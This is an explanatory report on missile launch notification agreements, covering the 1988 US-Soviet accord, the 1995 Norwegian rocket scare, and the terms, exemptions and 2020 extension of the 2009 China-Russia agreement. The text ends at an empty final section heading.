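# China's missile launch notification agreement with Russia and the lack of one with the United States

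## What a launch notification does

A launch notification is a message one government sends another before a missile or space launch, giving the planned time and place and often the kind of rocket. It is meant to keep the receiving government from mistaking a test for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty during the Cold War to send each other these messages, and Russia has continued the exchange with the United States. China signed a notification agreement with Russia in October 2009 but has none with the United States.

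The missiles that matter most here are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have a range above 5,500 km, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). States that own them regularly fire them without warheads. *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit* (Cook, 2026) reported one such flight, of an unarmed Minuteman III launched from Vandenberg in California late on 17 November 2026. The US Air Force said that it had scheduled the test years earlier. It carries out several a year to train crews, measure accuracy and check that a missile designed for ten years of service still works after more than fifty.

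A missile test and an attack look the same at first to a distant country. Early-warning satellites use infrared sensors to detect the hot exhaust of a large rocket soon after launch. They lose the missile when its engines burn out a few minutes later. Ground radars must then pick it up once it climbs above their horizon and track it to predict where it will land. Neither the satellites nor the radars can show whether it carries a warhead or test equipment. A space launch vehicle, the rocket that puts a satellite into orbit, can also look much like a long-range missile in its first minutes.

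A country that detects a missile launch has little time to judge whether it is an attack. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast may take less than half that. Before the missile lands, the country must detect the launch, assess it, call the head of state and make any decision. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study of launch notifications, trace the superpowers' interest in risk reduction partly to this loss of decision time, which came with the first missiles able to reach the other side's homeland.

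Prior notification gives the watch officer something to compare the signal with, though it doesn't improve the sensors. If a rocket rises from the area the other government announced, on one of the announced days, and heads for the announced stretch of ocean, the officer has a ready explanation within the first minutes.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia detected what looked like a four-stage missile off Norway's northern coast. Its altitude and the distance it travelled seemed to match the Trident II, which American submarines carry, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The object was actually a Black Brant XII, a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. The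 Norwegians had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, according to the Nuclear Museum, but this one was much bigger than the earlier ones and about the size of a Trident.

Norway's Foreign Ministry had announced the launches in a note dated 21 December 1994. The note covered three rockets, one of them a four-stage Black Brant XII, which could be launched on any day between 15 January and 10 February, between 5 a.m. and noon. It also listed the areas where each stage would fall. The ministry sent the note to the heads of the foreign missions in Oslo, asked them to pass the information to their national authorities, and told them no reply was necessary. The warning therefore had to go from an embassy to Moscow, then to the armed forces, and then to a radar crew in the far north, and nobody in Oslo could know whether it had arrived.

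The notification had not reached the radar crew, and accounts disagree on where it stopped. According to the Nuclear Museum, a bureaucratic error probably kept it from reaching Russian officials at all. The Jamestown Foundation reported in 1999 that it was lost inside the Russian bureaucracy before it reached the missile force's command center. A history page of the US European Command (EUCOM) says that thirty countries were notified and that Russia knew about the launch, but the radar technicians did not. It is also possible that someone in Moscow registered the note but did not notice that this rocket would be larger than any launched from that range before.

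Popular retellings tend to overstate what is known about how close the incident came to disaster. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", then asks whether it was. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase". But according to EUCOM's account, Russian observers quickly established that the rocket was flying away from Russian airspace, and the general consensus is that Yeltsin saw no basis for an attack. It is safe to conclude only that a scientific flight, announced a month ahead, set off an alert that reached Yeltsin because the announcement had not reached the radar operators.

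In January 1999 Norway launched another research rocket, again with notice to Russia. The Jamestown Foundation reported that this time the spokesman of the Russian missile force announced matter-of-factly that the sensors had detected the rocket and confirmed that it posed no threat. The notice and the memory of the 1995 launch presumably both helped.

### The 1988 agreement

Washington and Moscow already had a better arrangement for announcing their own missile launches, though it did not cover Norwegian ones. It began with the Accident Measures Agreement of 1971, a short accord on preventing accidental nuclear war. Article 4, as Alberque and colleagues quote it, obliged each side to announce planned missile launches that would go "beyond its national territory in the direction of the other Party". A launch had to meet both conditions, so a Soviet missile fired from one end of Siberia to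 the other needed no announcement, and neither did one fired out to sea away from the United States.

SALT II, the 1979 arms limitation treaty, would have extended the duty to give notice to all ICBM launches except single ones that stayed over national territory. It would not have covered submarine missiles, and it never entered into force. In November 1982 President Ronald Reagan proposed notice of all test launches of ICBMs, SLBMs and land-based intermediate-range missiles, whatever their direction. The Soviet side at first refused to consider such measures apart from a full arms reduction treaty. In the talks on that treaty, START, the two delegations drafted similar passages on launch notices, and in mid-May 1988 the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, suggested signing the passage as a separate agreement. He and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed it in Moscow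 on 31 May, and it took effect the same day.

The Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement (1988) has six short articles and remains the standard form for such agreements. Article I covers "any launch" of an ICBM or SLBM in any direction, including flights over home territory. The launching side must give the planned date, launch area and area of impact at least 24 hours ahead.

Under Article II, a notice is valid for four days from the date it gives. If bad weather or a technical fault delays the launch within those four days, or if the launching side cancels it, that side does not have to send another notice. This reduces the number of messages, but the recipient knows only roughly when the launch will happen and may spend all four days expecting one that has been cancelled.

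Article III sets how precisely a notice must give locations. For a launch from land, the notice names the area. For a launch from a submarine, it need only name the body of water or a quadrant of the ocean, a ninety-degree sector covering about a quarter of it, because navies closely guard the positions of their missile submarines. The notice must give geographic coordinates for the impact area, either of its boundary points or of the center of a circle with a stated radius. The notifying side decides how large the area is.

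The 1988 agreement does not require either side to give the missile type, the hour of launch or a description of the payload, or to send a post-launch notification confirming that the launch took place. The 1991 START treaty added the missile type to the notification and extended the duty to ICBMs and SLBMs used to carry objects into the upper atmosphere or space. It also gave each side access to the other's telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits about its flight. Those additions lapsed in December 2009. The 1988 agreement has no expiry date, and either party must give twelve months' written notice to withdraw.

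The messages go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed in September 1987 to set up. A working group in Congress had proposed "crisis control centres" in 1983 to carry routine notices in quiet times and provide a reliable line in a crisis. Translators and arms control specialists staff the offices, which have since taken on the notices under most other arms agreements between the two countries. Each center has a counterpart whose job is to receive such messages and send them on, whereas in the Norwegian case an embassy received a circular and had to guess who at home might need it.

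In September 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to something more ambitious, which was to share data from their early-warning systems. A memorandum of June 2000 provided for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together around the clock. Each side would report what its sensors had detected, so that the other could check a declared launch against an independent observation. The first of three phases covered ICBMs and SLBMs, the second covered any ballistic missile with a range above 1,500 km or a peak altitude above 500 km, and the third lowered the range to 500 km and widened the reporting of other countries' launches. A second memorandum, of December 2000, added notices before and after launches, including those of space launch vehicles. None of it came into operation. Alberque and colleagues attribute the failure to disputes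 over funding, liability and taxes, to the priority that George W. Bush's administration gave to missile defense, and to Russia's refusal to go ahead while the United States pursued missile defense with NATO in Europe. Talks resumed under Barack Obama, but the two sides abandoned them after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

### Whether it still operates

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing its central limits informally, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The expiry did not end the two countries' duty to notify each other of launches, which comes from a separate 1988 agreement. Even if one party had given notice of withdrawal from that agreement on the same day, the duty would have run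 until February 2027. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), published that day, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko nevertheless described the notifications as a New START practice worth keeping.

The 1988 agreement had already survived an earlier dispute over New START. Russia stopped implementing that treaty in February 2023. In June, the United States withheld telemetry and some of the notices the treaty required, including those on the location of missiles and launchers, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). Russia said it kept sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement throughout, and Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since 1988.

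Since the expiry, the direct testimony has come from Russia. In March 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the agreement was working, according to RIA Novosti's *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков* (2026). On 12 May the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed that Russia had notified the United States and other countries before testing its new Sarmat ICBM. TASS added in *Russia notified US, other countries of Sarmat tests* (2026) that such notices pass through the Russian risk reduction center, which operates automatically. In August the Foreign Ministry said that Russia and the United States exchange launch notices on a reciprocal basis, as RT reported in *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing updated on 19 November,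 also records that Russian officials have restated their commitment to the practice.

The United States has said less about the agreement than Russia has. In April 2025, ten months before New START ended, the State Department said the agreement remained in force "independent of New START." Alberque and colleagues infer continued compliance from the absence of accusations by either government. This evidence is indirect but not weak, because the United States would know at once if Russia launched a missile without notice, and it has recently had little reason to keep quiet about a breach. Both countries very probably still notify each other of launches, though the evidence for American notifications since February consists of inference and Russian statements.

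### Notifications and hazard notices

Governments also issue public warnings before missile tests, which press reports often confuse with launch notifications. These warn pilots (NOTAMs) or ships' crews (navigational warnings) to keep out of a given area for a given time. They are a civil safety measure based on the conventions on aviation and on safety at sea. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea also required both countries to issue such warnings three to five days before any activity that might endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas.

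A hazard notice may close a patch of ocean for six hours without giving the reason, which could be a missile, a falling rocket stage or gunnery practice. China regularly issues such notices before space launches and military exercises. Analysts who map the closed areas can often guess that a rocket is coming, and sometimes from where. Such a guess is a poor substitute for a message that identifies a missile launch and is sent between governments through a channel both of them staff.

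Forty-one states, including the United States, drew the same distinction at the Conference on Disarmament on 11 August 2026. In the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, published by Norway's Mission in Geneva (2026), they asked every country that launches long-range missiles or space rockets to notify others at least 24 hours ahead, giving the general class of the rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. That is close to the formula in the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code from 2002. The states also asked separately for clear notices to airmen and mariners, as an additional duty.

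### What a notification cannot do

A launch notification does not restrict weapons. The 1988 agreement requires timely notice but does not ban any missile or limit how many a government may build or fire. The 41 states cited this in favor of regular notices, saying that they "do not constrain any nation's military development or operational needs". The claim about operational needs is more open to dispute than the one about military development. A foreign navy that knows a day ahead where a missile will come down can send ships and aircraft to collect data on it, and a government may well consider that an operational disadvantage.

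A notification also cannot prove that a launch is harmless. It is a statement by the party with the most to gain from a false one, and the 1988 agreement does not provide for inspecting the missile before it flies. Alberque and colleagues raise a version of this worry about the 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan, which allows several launches in one window and so could raise fears that a test might be cover for a surprise attack. The recipient's protection is that it can compare the notice with the flight. If the notice describes a single missile bound for an empty patch of ocean, the recipient's radars will show if thirty are launched or if one turns towards a city.

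A state can send a truthful launch notification before attacking a third country. In November 2024 Russia notified the United States before it fired its Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notification served its purpose of keeping Washington from misreading the launch, but it did not protect the people of Dnipro.

The absence of a notice proves just as little, because the state that launched the rocket may never have promised to announce it. American officers watching a Chinese launch have to bear this in mind, since China has no launch notification agreement with the United States.

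## The 2009 agreement between China and Russia

Since December 2010, the 2009 agreement has required China and Russia to tell each other in advance about long-range missiles they fire in certain directions and about every rocket they send into orbit. It does not cover missiles that China fires into the Pacific.

### Decades without notice

China and the Soviet Union did not notify each other of missile launches during the Cold War, at first because they were close allies and later because they were enemies. In the 1950s, Soviet specialists helped China start its missile program and shared the technology of the R-2, a short-range missile. Moscow was largely supplying the program, so it had little need for formal notices. Soviet advisers left in 1960, and in 1969 the two armies fought along their border. Each side tracked the other's missile tests by radar, satellite and other intelligence.

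Alberque and colleagues conclude from this history that governments adopt such measures when they trust each other, and that technical need alone is not enough. The American and Soviet experience only partly supports this. Some easing of tension seems to have been necessary, since Washington and Moscow made their 1971 and 1988 agreements while relations were improving. But they did not have to be friends, as each still had thousands of nuclear weapons ready for use against the other.

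Relations between Beijing and Moscow began to recover in the late 1980s. In a July 1986 speech, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev addressed China's main grievances, including the Soviet troops in Afghanistan and along the Chinese border. He visited Beijing in 1989. The two governments agreed on guidelines for reducing forces near the border in April 1990 and on the course of the border's eastern section in May 1991. The Soviet Union broke up before they had reached any agreement on missile launches. President Boris Yeltsin visited Beijing in December 1992 and promised that Russia would finish the troop reductions by 2000.

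### The 1994 agreements

On 12 July 1994 China and Russia signed an agreement on preventing dangerous military activities. They took most of it from a 1989 American–Soviet agreement but added rules for "temporarily dangerous" areas of sea that, according to Alberque and colleagues, appear in none of Moscow's similar agreements with other countries. Either side may declare such an area outside territorial waters, where it plans an exercise, live firing or a missile test. It tells the other side where the area is and how long the danger will last. The other side must then keep its ships and aircraft out and not interfere with what goes on there. If one strays in by accident, the firing has to stop until it has left.

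The agreement also provides for "special attention areas", which need the consent of both sides, and for an emergency channel between ships, aircraft and units that meet in dangerous circumstances. It forbids using lasers that could blind the other side's personnel. The two countries report incidents to each other through the military attachés at their embassies, whereas under the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, the naval staffs deal with each other directly. Alberque and colleagues suggest that the indirect route may reflect the Chinese Communist Party's insistence on controlling the armed forces' dealings with foreigners.

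The declared danger areas were a modest step towards the launch agreement, though Alberque and colleagues call them a significant one. A declaration resembles a public hazard notice, and it does not cover missiles that come down on land. But it gives the testing state the other government's promise to stay away, which a warning to mariners cannot.

On 3 September 1994 the two presidents issued a joint declaration that neither country would use nuclear weapons first against the other or keep its strategic nuclear missiles targeted on the other. Their 2001 treaty of friendship repeated the pledge. Such a promise may improve relations, but nobody can see from outside where a missile in its silo is aimed, and its launch crew can change the target. When a Chinese missile took off in the direction of Russia, the pledge gave a Russian radar crew no information about that particular missile.

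The two governments also set up direct lines for their leaders in 1998 and for their defense ministries in 2008. Moscow could use these lines to ask about a launch after detecting it, but the call would take minutes that a notice the day before would save.

### Why Russia wanted an agreement

Russia's main worry was the direction of Chinese tests. Most Chinese ICBM tests head north or north-east, towards Russian territory, according to Alberque and colleagues. The 2009 agreement also requires notice of launches to the west and north-west, so the negotiators evidently considered flights to China's western desert ranges too. The shortest path from Beijing to Moscow starts almost exactly north-west, so a missile bound for a Chinese desert and one bound for European Russia could start on fairly similar headings and differ mainly in how long their engines burn.

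On 6 April 2008, Presidents Vladimir Putin and George W. Bush met at Putin's residence in Sochi and discussed how little China disclosed about its missiles. Putin told Bush that his foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was working hard to conclude a launch notification agreement with Beijing, as Alberque and colleagues report from the American record of the meeting. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2008), which the US government declassified in August 2025, lists Lavrov among the participants. Moscow was clearly the side pressing for the agreement.

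China and Russia signed the agreement eighteen months later, on 13 October 2009, along with a large package of economic deals, while Putin, by then prime minister, was visiting Beijing. According to Interfax's *Russia-China document on missile launch notification good for mutual trust*, General Alexander Kolmakov, Russia's first deputy defense minister, and Ma Xiaotian, deputy chief of the Chinese general staff, signed it as both prime ministers watched. Putin called it a step towards more trust and a stronger strategic partnership.

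In *Missile pact a potential breakthrough*, published in the state newspaper *China Daily*, Zhang (2009) interviewed Chinese experts who were less enthusiastic about the agreement's military value. Li Bin, a professor of arms control at Tsinghua University, said the agreement was "very important" to Russia "but not to China". He thought Moscow wanted to spread such agreements around the world to strengthen its position in disarmament talks with the United States. He said China would "pay no price" by signing, and that signing would help its relations with Russia. Li Daguang of the National Defense University emphasized the agreement's political meaning, saying that launch plans were "a core national secret" that only "very friendly countries" would share.

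These two judgments are hard to combine, since a government loses something by sharing its launch plans if they are a core secret. The terms of the agreement largely reconcile them by letting China keep quiet about many of its launches and requiring Russia to keep the rest confidential.

Chinese commentators also distinguished the agreement from the American–Russian ones. Zhai Dequan of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association told *China Daily* that China "won't sign such an offensive agreement". RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, noted that Chinese media used the same label for the American–Russian accord without explaining it. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia Agree on Launch Notification* interpreted the distinction to mean that the new agreement did not limit either side's nuclear arsenal, but the American–Russian launch agreements did not limit arsenals either.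 It seems more likely that Beijing disliked being compared to two countries that had signed their notification agreements as adversaries.

The 2009 agreement was China's first promise to tell a foreign government about individual missile launches. China had stayed out of the Hague Code, whose members agree to give such notice. Arms Control Today wrote that China had never before taken part in bilateral arms control measures with Russia or the United States, which is true only if the border agreements and the two agreements of 1994 do not count as arms control.

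The 2009 agreement needed ratification, unlike the American–Soviet agreement of 1988. The Russian government sent it to parliament in July 2010, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia submits agreement on missile launches signed with China to State Duma* (2010). The lower house passed it on 20 October and the upper house approved it a week later, according to Interfax's *Medvedev signs into law bill ratifying Russian-Chinese agreement on missile launch notification*. The agreement entered into force on 16 December 2010 for ten years, and the two governments have since extended it to 2030.

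### What the agreement requires

The governments did not release the provisions at the signing. Alberque and colleagues have since summarized them article by article. They note that the preamble presents the agreement as a way to increase trust and does not mention nuclear war. The preamble of the 1988 agreement opens with the danger of a nuclear war through "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident".

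The agreement defines a ballistic missile as one that delivers a weapon, has a range above 2,000 km and follows a ballistic path for most of its flight, coasting after its engines burn out. The 1988 agreement covers land-based missiles only if their range exceeds 5,500 km. In 2009 the lower threshold mattered far more for China than for Russia, because China was free to build land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, while a treaty with the United States prohibited Russia from having them until 2019.

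The 2,000 km threshold excludes many missiles that could hit Russia from China. Khabarovsk and Vladivostok are so close to the border that a missile with a range of a few hundred kilometers could reach either city. The threshold also has two possible readings. Interfax described the duty as applying to missiles launched "at a range exceeding 2,000 km", which could mean the distance of the particular flight. The wording of the definition suggests that it refers to the missile's maximum range, in which case an ICBM counts even if it flies almost straight up and lands 1,000 km away.

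China must give notice of missiles it launches to the west, north-west, north or north-east (Article 2.3). Russia must do so for launches to the east, north-east, south or south-east (Article 2.4). If each compass point stands for an eighth of the horizon, each country must give notice for half of all possible headings. Going clockwise, China's half runs from about west-south-west to east-north-east, and Russia's from about north-north-east to south-south-west.

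The Russian list probably includes north-east because the Earth's curvature means that some missiles fired from Russia towards China would start out in that direction, even though China lies to the south and south-east of most of Russia. The shortest route from Moscow to Harbin, in north-eastern China, begins about 60 degrees east of north, although Harbin is ten degrees of latitude further south than Moscow.

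Both countries must announce every launch of a space rocket, whatever its direction. Article 3 extends this to launches by third parties from Chinese or Russian soil, such as a foreign company's satellite launch. Article 4 covers missiles and space rockets that either country launches from the territory of another state. This matters chiefly for Russia, which launches many of its space rockets from Baikonur in Kazakhstan.

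The country planning a launch must send notice at most 30 days and at least 24 hours beforehand, and the notice stays valid for 14 days. Those 14 days presumably start on the planned launch date, like the four-day period in the 1988 agreement, because otherwise a notice sent a month ahead would expire before the launch. If China plans to fire a missile at noon on 10 March, for example, it may notify Russia as early as 8 February and must do so by noon on 9 March. If bad weather delays the launch, China can probably wait until about 24 March without sending a new notice.

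That is convenient for the side preparing the launch but leaves the other side uncertain for longer. The 2009 agreement partly makes up for this by requiring a post-launch notification, which the 1988 agreement does not. The launching side must report the date of the launch within 48 hours. If China launches the missile in the example at noon on 12 March, it must notify Russia by noon on 14 March, so that Russia no longer has to expect the launch.

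The notice gives the category of the rocket, the launch area, and the planned date and time of launch. For the recipient, the time is a real improvement on the 1988 agreement. For launches at sea, the notice gives the area as a body of water or an ocean quadrant, a formula the negotiators copied from the 1988 agreement. For a missile, it must also give the expected area of impact, or several areas if the missile carries more than one warhead. For a space launch, it instead gives the azimuth, the compass bearing on which the rocket sets out.

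The agreement also covers several missiles launched close together, which could look like the start of an attack. It defines launches less than five minutes apart as simultaneous and launches within an hour of each other as nearly simultaneous. The launching side may send one notice for such a group or a separate notice for each missile (Article 6).

Article 9 requires both governments to keep all notices confidential, so Russia may not tell the United States, or anyone else, what China has told it about a coming launch. Outsiders therefore cannot count the notices and compare them with the launches. Under Article 10, the parties meet at least once a year to discuss how the agreement is working, and either side can use these meetings to raise a late or confusing notice without causing a diplomatic incident.

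### The right to withhold a notice

Article 2.5 allows each side to withhold advance notice of some missile launches. Alberque and colleagues report that each country could withhold notice of one launch in the first five years and may do so for two launches a year after that. Another reading, from the time of the agreement's ratification, gives the same limit for the later period but no number for the first five years, when each country could withhold notice in exceptional cases.

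The two versions differ on how the right to withhold launch notifications changed. In the first, it grew from one launch in five years to ten in five years, while in the second it had no numerical limit at first and later became stricter. The second version fits a measure meant to build trust gradually, though China may instead have accepted a strict limit at first in return for more freedom later. Translation could explain the difference. Neither Russian nor Chinese has an indefinite article, so a phrase that means "a launch" can be translated into English as "one launch". This is a guess, and it remains unclear which version is correct for the years from 2010 to 2015. The two versions agree from December 2015 onwards.

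The exemption for two launches a year can cover a sizable share of Russia's ballistic missile launches. In July 2010 a deputy chief of the Russian general staff said that Russia carried out 10 to 12 a year and would keep to that level, according to Space Daily's *Russia To Test-Launch 10-12 ICBMs A Year Through 2020* (2010). Even if all of them flew in the listed directions, Russia could choose not to notify China of one in every five or six. Space launches do not appear to have a similar exemption.

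Which launches a government exempts matters more than how many. It would naturally use its two exemptions for the tests it most wants to hide, such as the first flight of a new missile. Those tests are also the most likely to puzzle the other side's radar operators, who have never seen that missile before. A routine firing of an old missile is easier to recognize and announce.

The exemption also means that Russia can infer less from the lack of a notice. If China had to announce every launch to the north-west, an unannounced one would mean a breach, a lost message or an attack. With two exemptions a year, an unannounced launch may also be legal. Moscow would have to judge it by its flight and by the state of relations at the time, as it did with Chinese launches before 2010. The exemption may cover only the message before the launch, in which case the message afterwards would still be due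 within 48 hours. That would help to settle suspicions after a test but would come far too late for the crew on duty.

### Which launches it covers

The table classifies six launches under the terms of the 2009 agreement, and again under the 1988 terms as if those applied between China and Russia. It does not account for the yearly exemptions.

| Launch | 2009 agreement | 1988 terms |
|---|---|---|
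| Chinese ICBM flown west to the inland desert range | Covered | Covered |
| Chinese ICBM or SLBM flown into the South Pacific | Not covered | Covered |
| Chinese satellite launch, any direction | Covered | Not covered |
| Russian ICBM flown to Kamchatka | Covered | Covered |
| Anti-satellite interceptor | Unclear | Not covered, unless the rocket is an ICBM or SLBM |
| China's 2021 test of an orbital glide weapon | Unclear | Unclear |

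The 2009 agreement best fits the flight to the desert. The missile never leaves China, but China must notify Russia because the missile heads west. The American–Soviet rule of 1971 exempted flights over home territory, so under that rule China could have fired ICBMs across its own deserts for decades without telling Russia.

Russia must notify China of a test from Plesetsk, a launch site in northern Russia, to Kamchatka, the Pacific peninsula where Russia has its main impact range. The missile flies about 5,700 km over Russian territory and adjacent waters and passes well north of China, but the rule depends only on its heading, which is north-east at launch. Russia would not have to notify China if a submarine fired in the opposite direction, from the Sea of Okhotsk towards the Arctic coast of European Russia, because the missile would head north-west. The rule also did not cover the Oreshnik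 that hit Dnipro, which flew west.

The agreement did not require China to tell Russia about its 2024 and 2026 launches into the Pacific, because east and south-east are not on the Chinese list of directions. In September 2024 China fired an ICBM more than 11,000 km into the South Pacific. In July 2026 it fired a submarine-launched missile more than 7,000 km from the South China Sea into the Pacific, as Kommersant's *Запускаю без предупреждения* (2026) reported. China would also not have to notify Russia of a missile fired towards Taiwan or India. It may have told Russia about the Pacific launches anyway, as it told some other governments on both occasions.

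Oddly, this means that two rockets leaving China on the same path can be treated differently. China must tell Russia the date, time and bearing of a satellite launch to the south-east, but it need not report an ICBM fired in the same direction. The rule makes sense if the aim is to keep Russia from mistaking a test for an attack on Russia. It is less suited to giving a general picture of what China is testing, which China had little reason to offer.

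The 1988 rule covers launches in every direction but fewer kinds of rocket than the 2009 agreement. The 2009 agreement requires China to notify Russia when it launches a missile with a range of 3,000 km westward, but the 1988 terms would not. If China and Russia had copied the 1988 text, Russia would have received notice of every Chinese ICBM flight into the Pacific, but not of medium-range tests or satellite launches.

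The agreement's definitions fit anti-satellite weapons poorly. In January 2007 a multistage missile launched from the area of China's Xichang launch center carried a vehicle that destroyed a Chinese weather satellite at an altitude of about 860 km, striking it head-on at about 8 km per second. The missile was not a space launch vehicle under the agreement because it did not put anything into orbit. Whether it was a ballistic missile depends on whether the vehicle it carried counts as a weapon being delivered or as an interceptor. The missile's range is also hard to state because such a rocket flies mostly upwards. The peak-altitude test in the 2000 plan for an American–Russian data center would at least have resolved the question of range.

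The agreement also does not cover scientific rockets. A research rocket like the Black Brant that alarmed the Russians in 1995 carries no weapon and falls back to Earth without entering orbit, so it fits neither definition. The agreement therefore does not require China to warn Russia before launching one, even towards Siberia.

### The orbital test of 2021

In 2021 China tested what Alberque and colleagues describe as a fractional orbital bombardment system. Such a weapon enters a low orbit and comes down on its target before completing a full circuit of the Earth. The Chinese version released a glider, which can steer through the atmosphere on its final approach. Because the weapon can travel around the planet, it can be launched south and still strike a country to the north.

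Alberque and colleagues argue that this, together with the longer range of ordinary missiles, makes the idea of a directional test "increasingly irrelevant". They are right about orbital weapons, but the argument is weaker for ordinary missiles. An ICBM launched south-east from China would have to fly most of the way round the world to reach Russia, far beyond a normal ICBM's range. Within minutes, Russia can use its sensors to tell from the missile's speed and heading that it will come down in the Pacific. The heading stops being reassuring only when the rocket can reach orbital speed, as any large space launcher can.

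It is also unclear which of the agreement's two definitions applies. If the rocket counts as a space launch vehicle because it carried an object into orbit, China had to announce the launch whatever its direction. But a space launch notice gives only a bearing, so it would not have included the glider's landing site, which Russia would most want to know.

If the rocket counts as a ballistic missile, the notice must include the impact area, but only if China launched it in one of the four listed directions. China could also have used one of its two exemptions for that year. The requirement that a missile follow a ballistic path for most of its flight is also hard to apply. A weapon coasting round the Earth with its engines off falls freely, much as an ICBM does, until it begins to glide. Whether it meets the requirement depends on whether the coasting counts as ballistic flight and how much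 of the journey it took up.

The last possibility is that neither definition applies. A lawyer could argue that a weapon has not entered orbit if it never circles the Earth completely, and that a glider is not a ballistic missile. China would then have owed Russia no notice for a weapon able to reach Russian territory from the south.

Gliders raise a similar problem, although they stay far below orbit. Both countries now have gliders that launch on ordinary ballistic missiles and then steer through the atmosphere for much of their flight. A strict reading of the definition could exclude those that glide longest, even when the rocket carrying them is an ICBM and looks like one to an early-warning satellite. The 1988 agreement avoids part of this problem because it refers to the launch of an ICBM, whatever the missile carries.

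The two governments may have settled such cases at their yearly meetings, which would be the natural place to do so. It is not publicly known whether China warned Russia before the 2021 test, because Article 9 would have kept any notice confidential.

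## The extension to 2030 and what is known of the agreement's record

On 15 December 2020, one day before the agreement was due to expire, China and Russia extended it to 16 December 2030. The Russian defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, signed a protocol amending the agreement during a video conference. Russia has said publicly that the agreement works, but both governments keep the notices secret, so outsiders have only indirect evidence of whether it does.

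### Why sources give two dates

The Russian government sent the protocol to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, in July 2021, and the Duma ratified it on 26 October, according to TASS's *Russia’s lower house extends ballistic missile launch notification deal with China*. On 23 November Shoigu told Wei that Russia had completed its internal procedures, TASS reported. The protocol came into force on 1 December, according to CGTN's *Extension of China-Russia deal on missile notification takes effect* (2021), which quotes Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin.

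Some writers therefore date the extension to 2020, when the two ministers signed it, and others to 2021, when the Duma approved it. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, says the Duma extended the agreement in 2021. The extra ten years run from December 2020 in either case, so the extension ends in 2030.

China's defense ministry announced that the extension took effect when it was signed, as Zhang (2020) reported in *Agreement on missiles extended by 10 years*. China's State Council (2020) also gave 15 December 2020 as the effective date. If the extension took effect then, it is unclear what came into force a year later.

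The two dates would be consistent if the protocol applied provisionally. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, governments may agree to start applying a treaty before they have ratified it. The announcements of December 2020 do not mention provisional application, but the explanatory note to the Russian bill is consistent with it. In the note, the government told the Duma that "continued implementation" of the agreement was in Russia's interest, which would be an odd phrase if the agreement had lapsed seven months earlier. Another possibility is that the Chinese ministry was describing only China's position, and the two militaries kept sending notices without a formal basis.

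This matters for at least one launch, China's test of its orbital glide weapon in the summer of 2021, which fell between the old expiry date and the protocol's entry into force. If the agreement did not apply during those fifty weeks, China owed Russia no notice of the test, whichever of the agreement's definitions the weapon fits. It seems more likely that the agreement applied provisionally, since neither government had an evident reason to leave a gap in an arrangement both were praising.

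### What the two governments say it achieved

In 2020, the Russian defense ministry said the agreement had "proven its effectiveness" over ten years and had made relations more trusting and open, in a statement that the magazine *New Defence Order. Strategy* published in full. The ministry said the exchange covered both upcoming and completed launches, which matches the agreement's terms. The Russian Foreign Ministry also called the agreement efficient that year and said it was meant to avoid misunderstandings and unexpected incidents, according to TASS's *Russia-China deal on notifying of missile launches shows mutual trust, Moscow says*.

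Neither ministry said how many notices the two sides had exchanged, how many had arrived late, or whether a notice had ever resolved an alarm at a Russian radar station. Such numbers would not have revealed where or when a particular missile flew, but both governments could easily cite the confidentiality rule as a reason to withhold them.

Chinese officials said less about how the agreement had worked. In the remarks that Zhang quotes, the defense ministry said that it showed the "uniqueness and high quality" of the partnership with Russia and helped to protect the global arms control system. Wang said much the same a year later. These claims are about what the agreement symbolizes, and officials could make them just as easily if the notices were patchy. The difference between the two governments fits what the Chinese expert Li Bin said in 2009, that the agreement mattered a great deal to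 Russia but not to China.

The Russian defense ministry also said that the extension was especially relevant because the United States was deploying missile defenses and intended to base shorter-range missiles in Asia. The agreement addresses neither. At most, it would help Russian officers rule out a Chinese test if they detected an unexpected launch in a region where American missiles were also based. The ministry more likely mentioned the United States to present the extension as a common front with China, so its statement is not evidence of how well the agreement works.

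China still cites the agreement as proof of its openness. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, lists it among the country's confidence-building measures, alongside the advance notice of missile launches that China has voluntarily given other countries. The passage records that China signed the agreement but does not describe how the exchange of notifications has gone.

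### What outsiders can check

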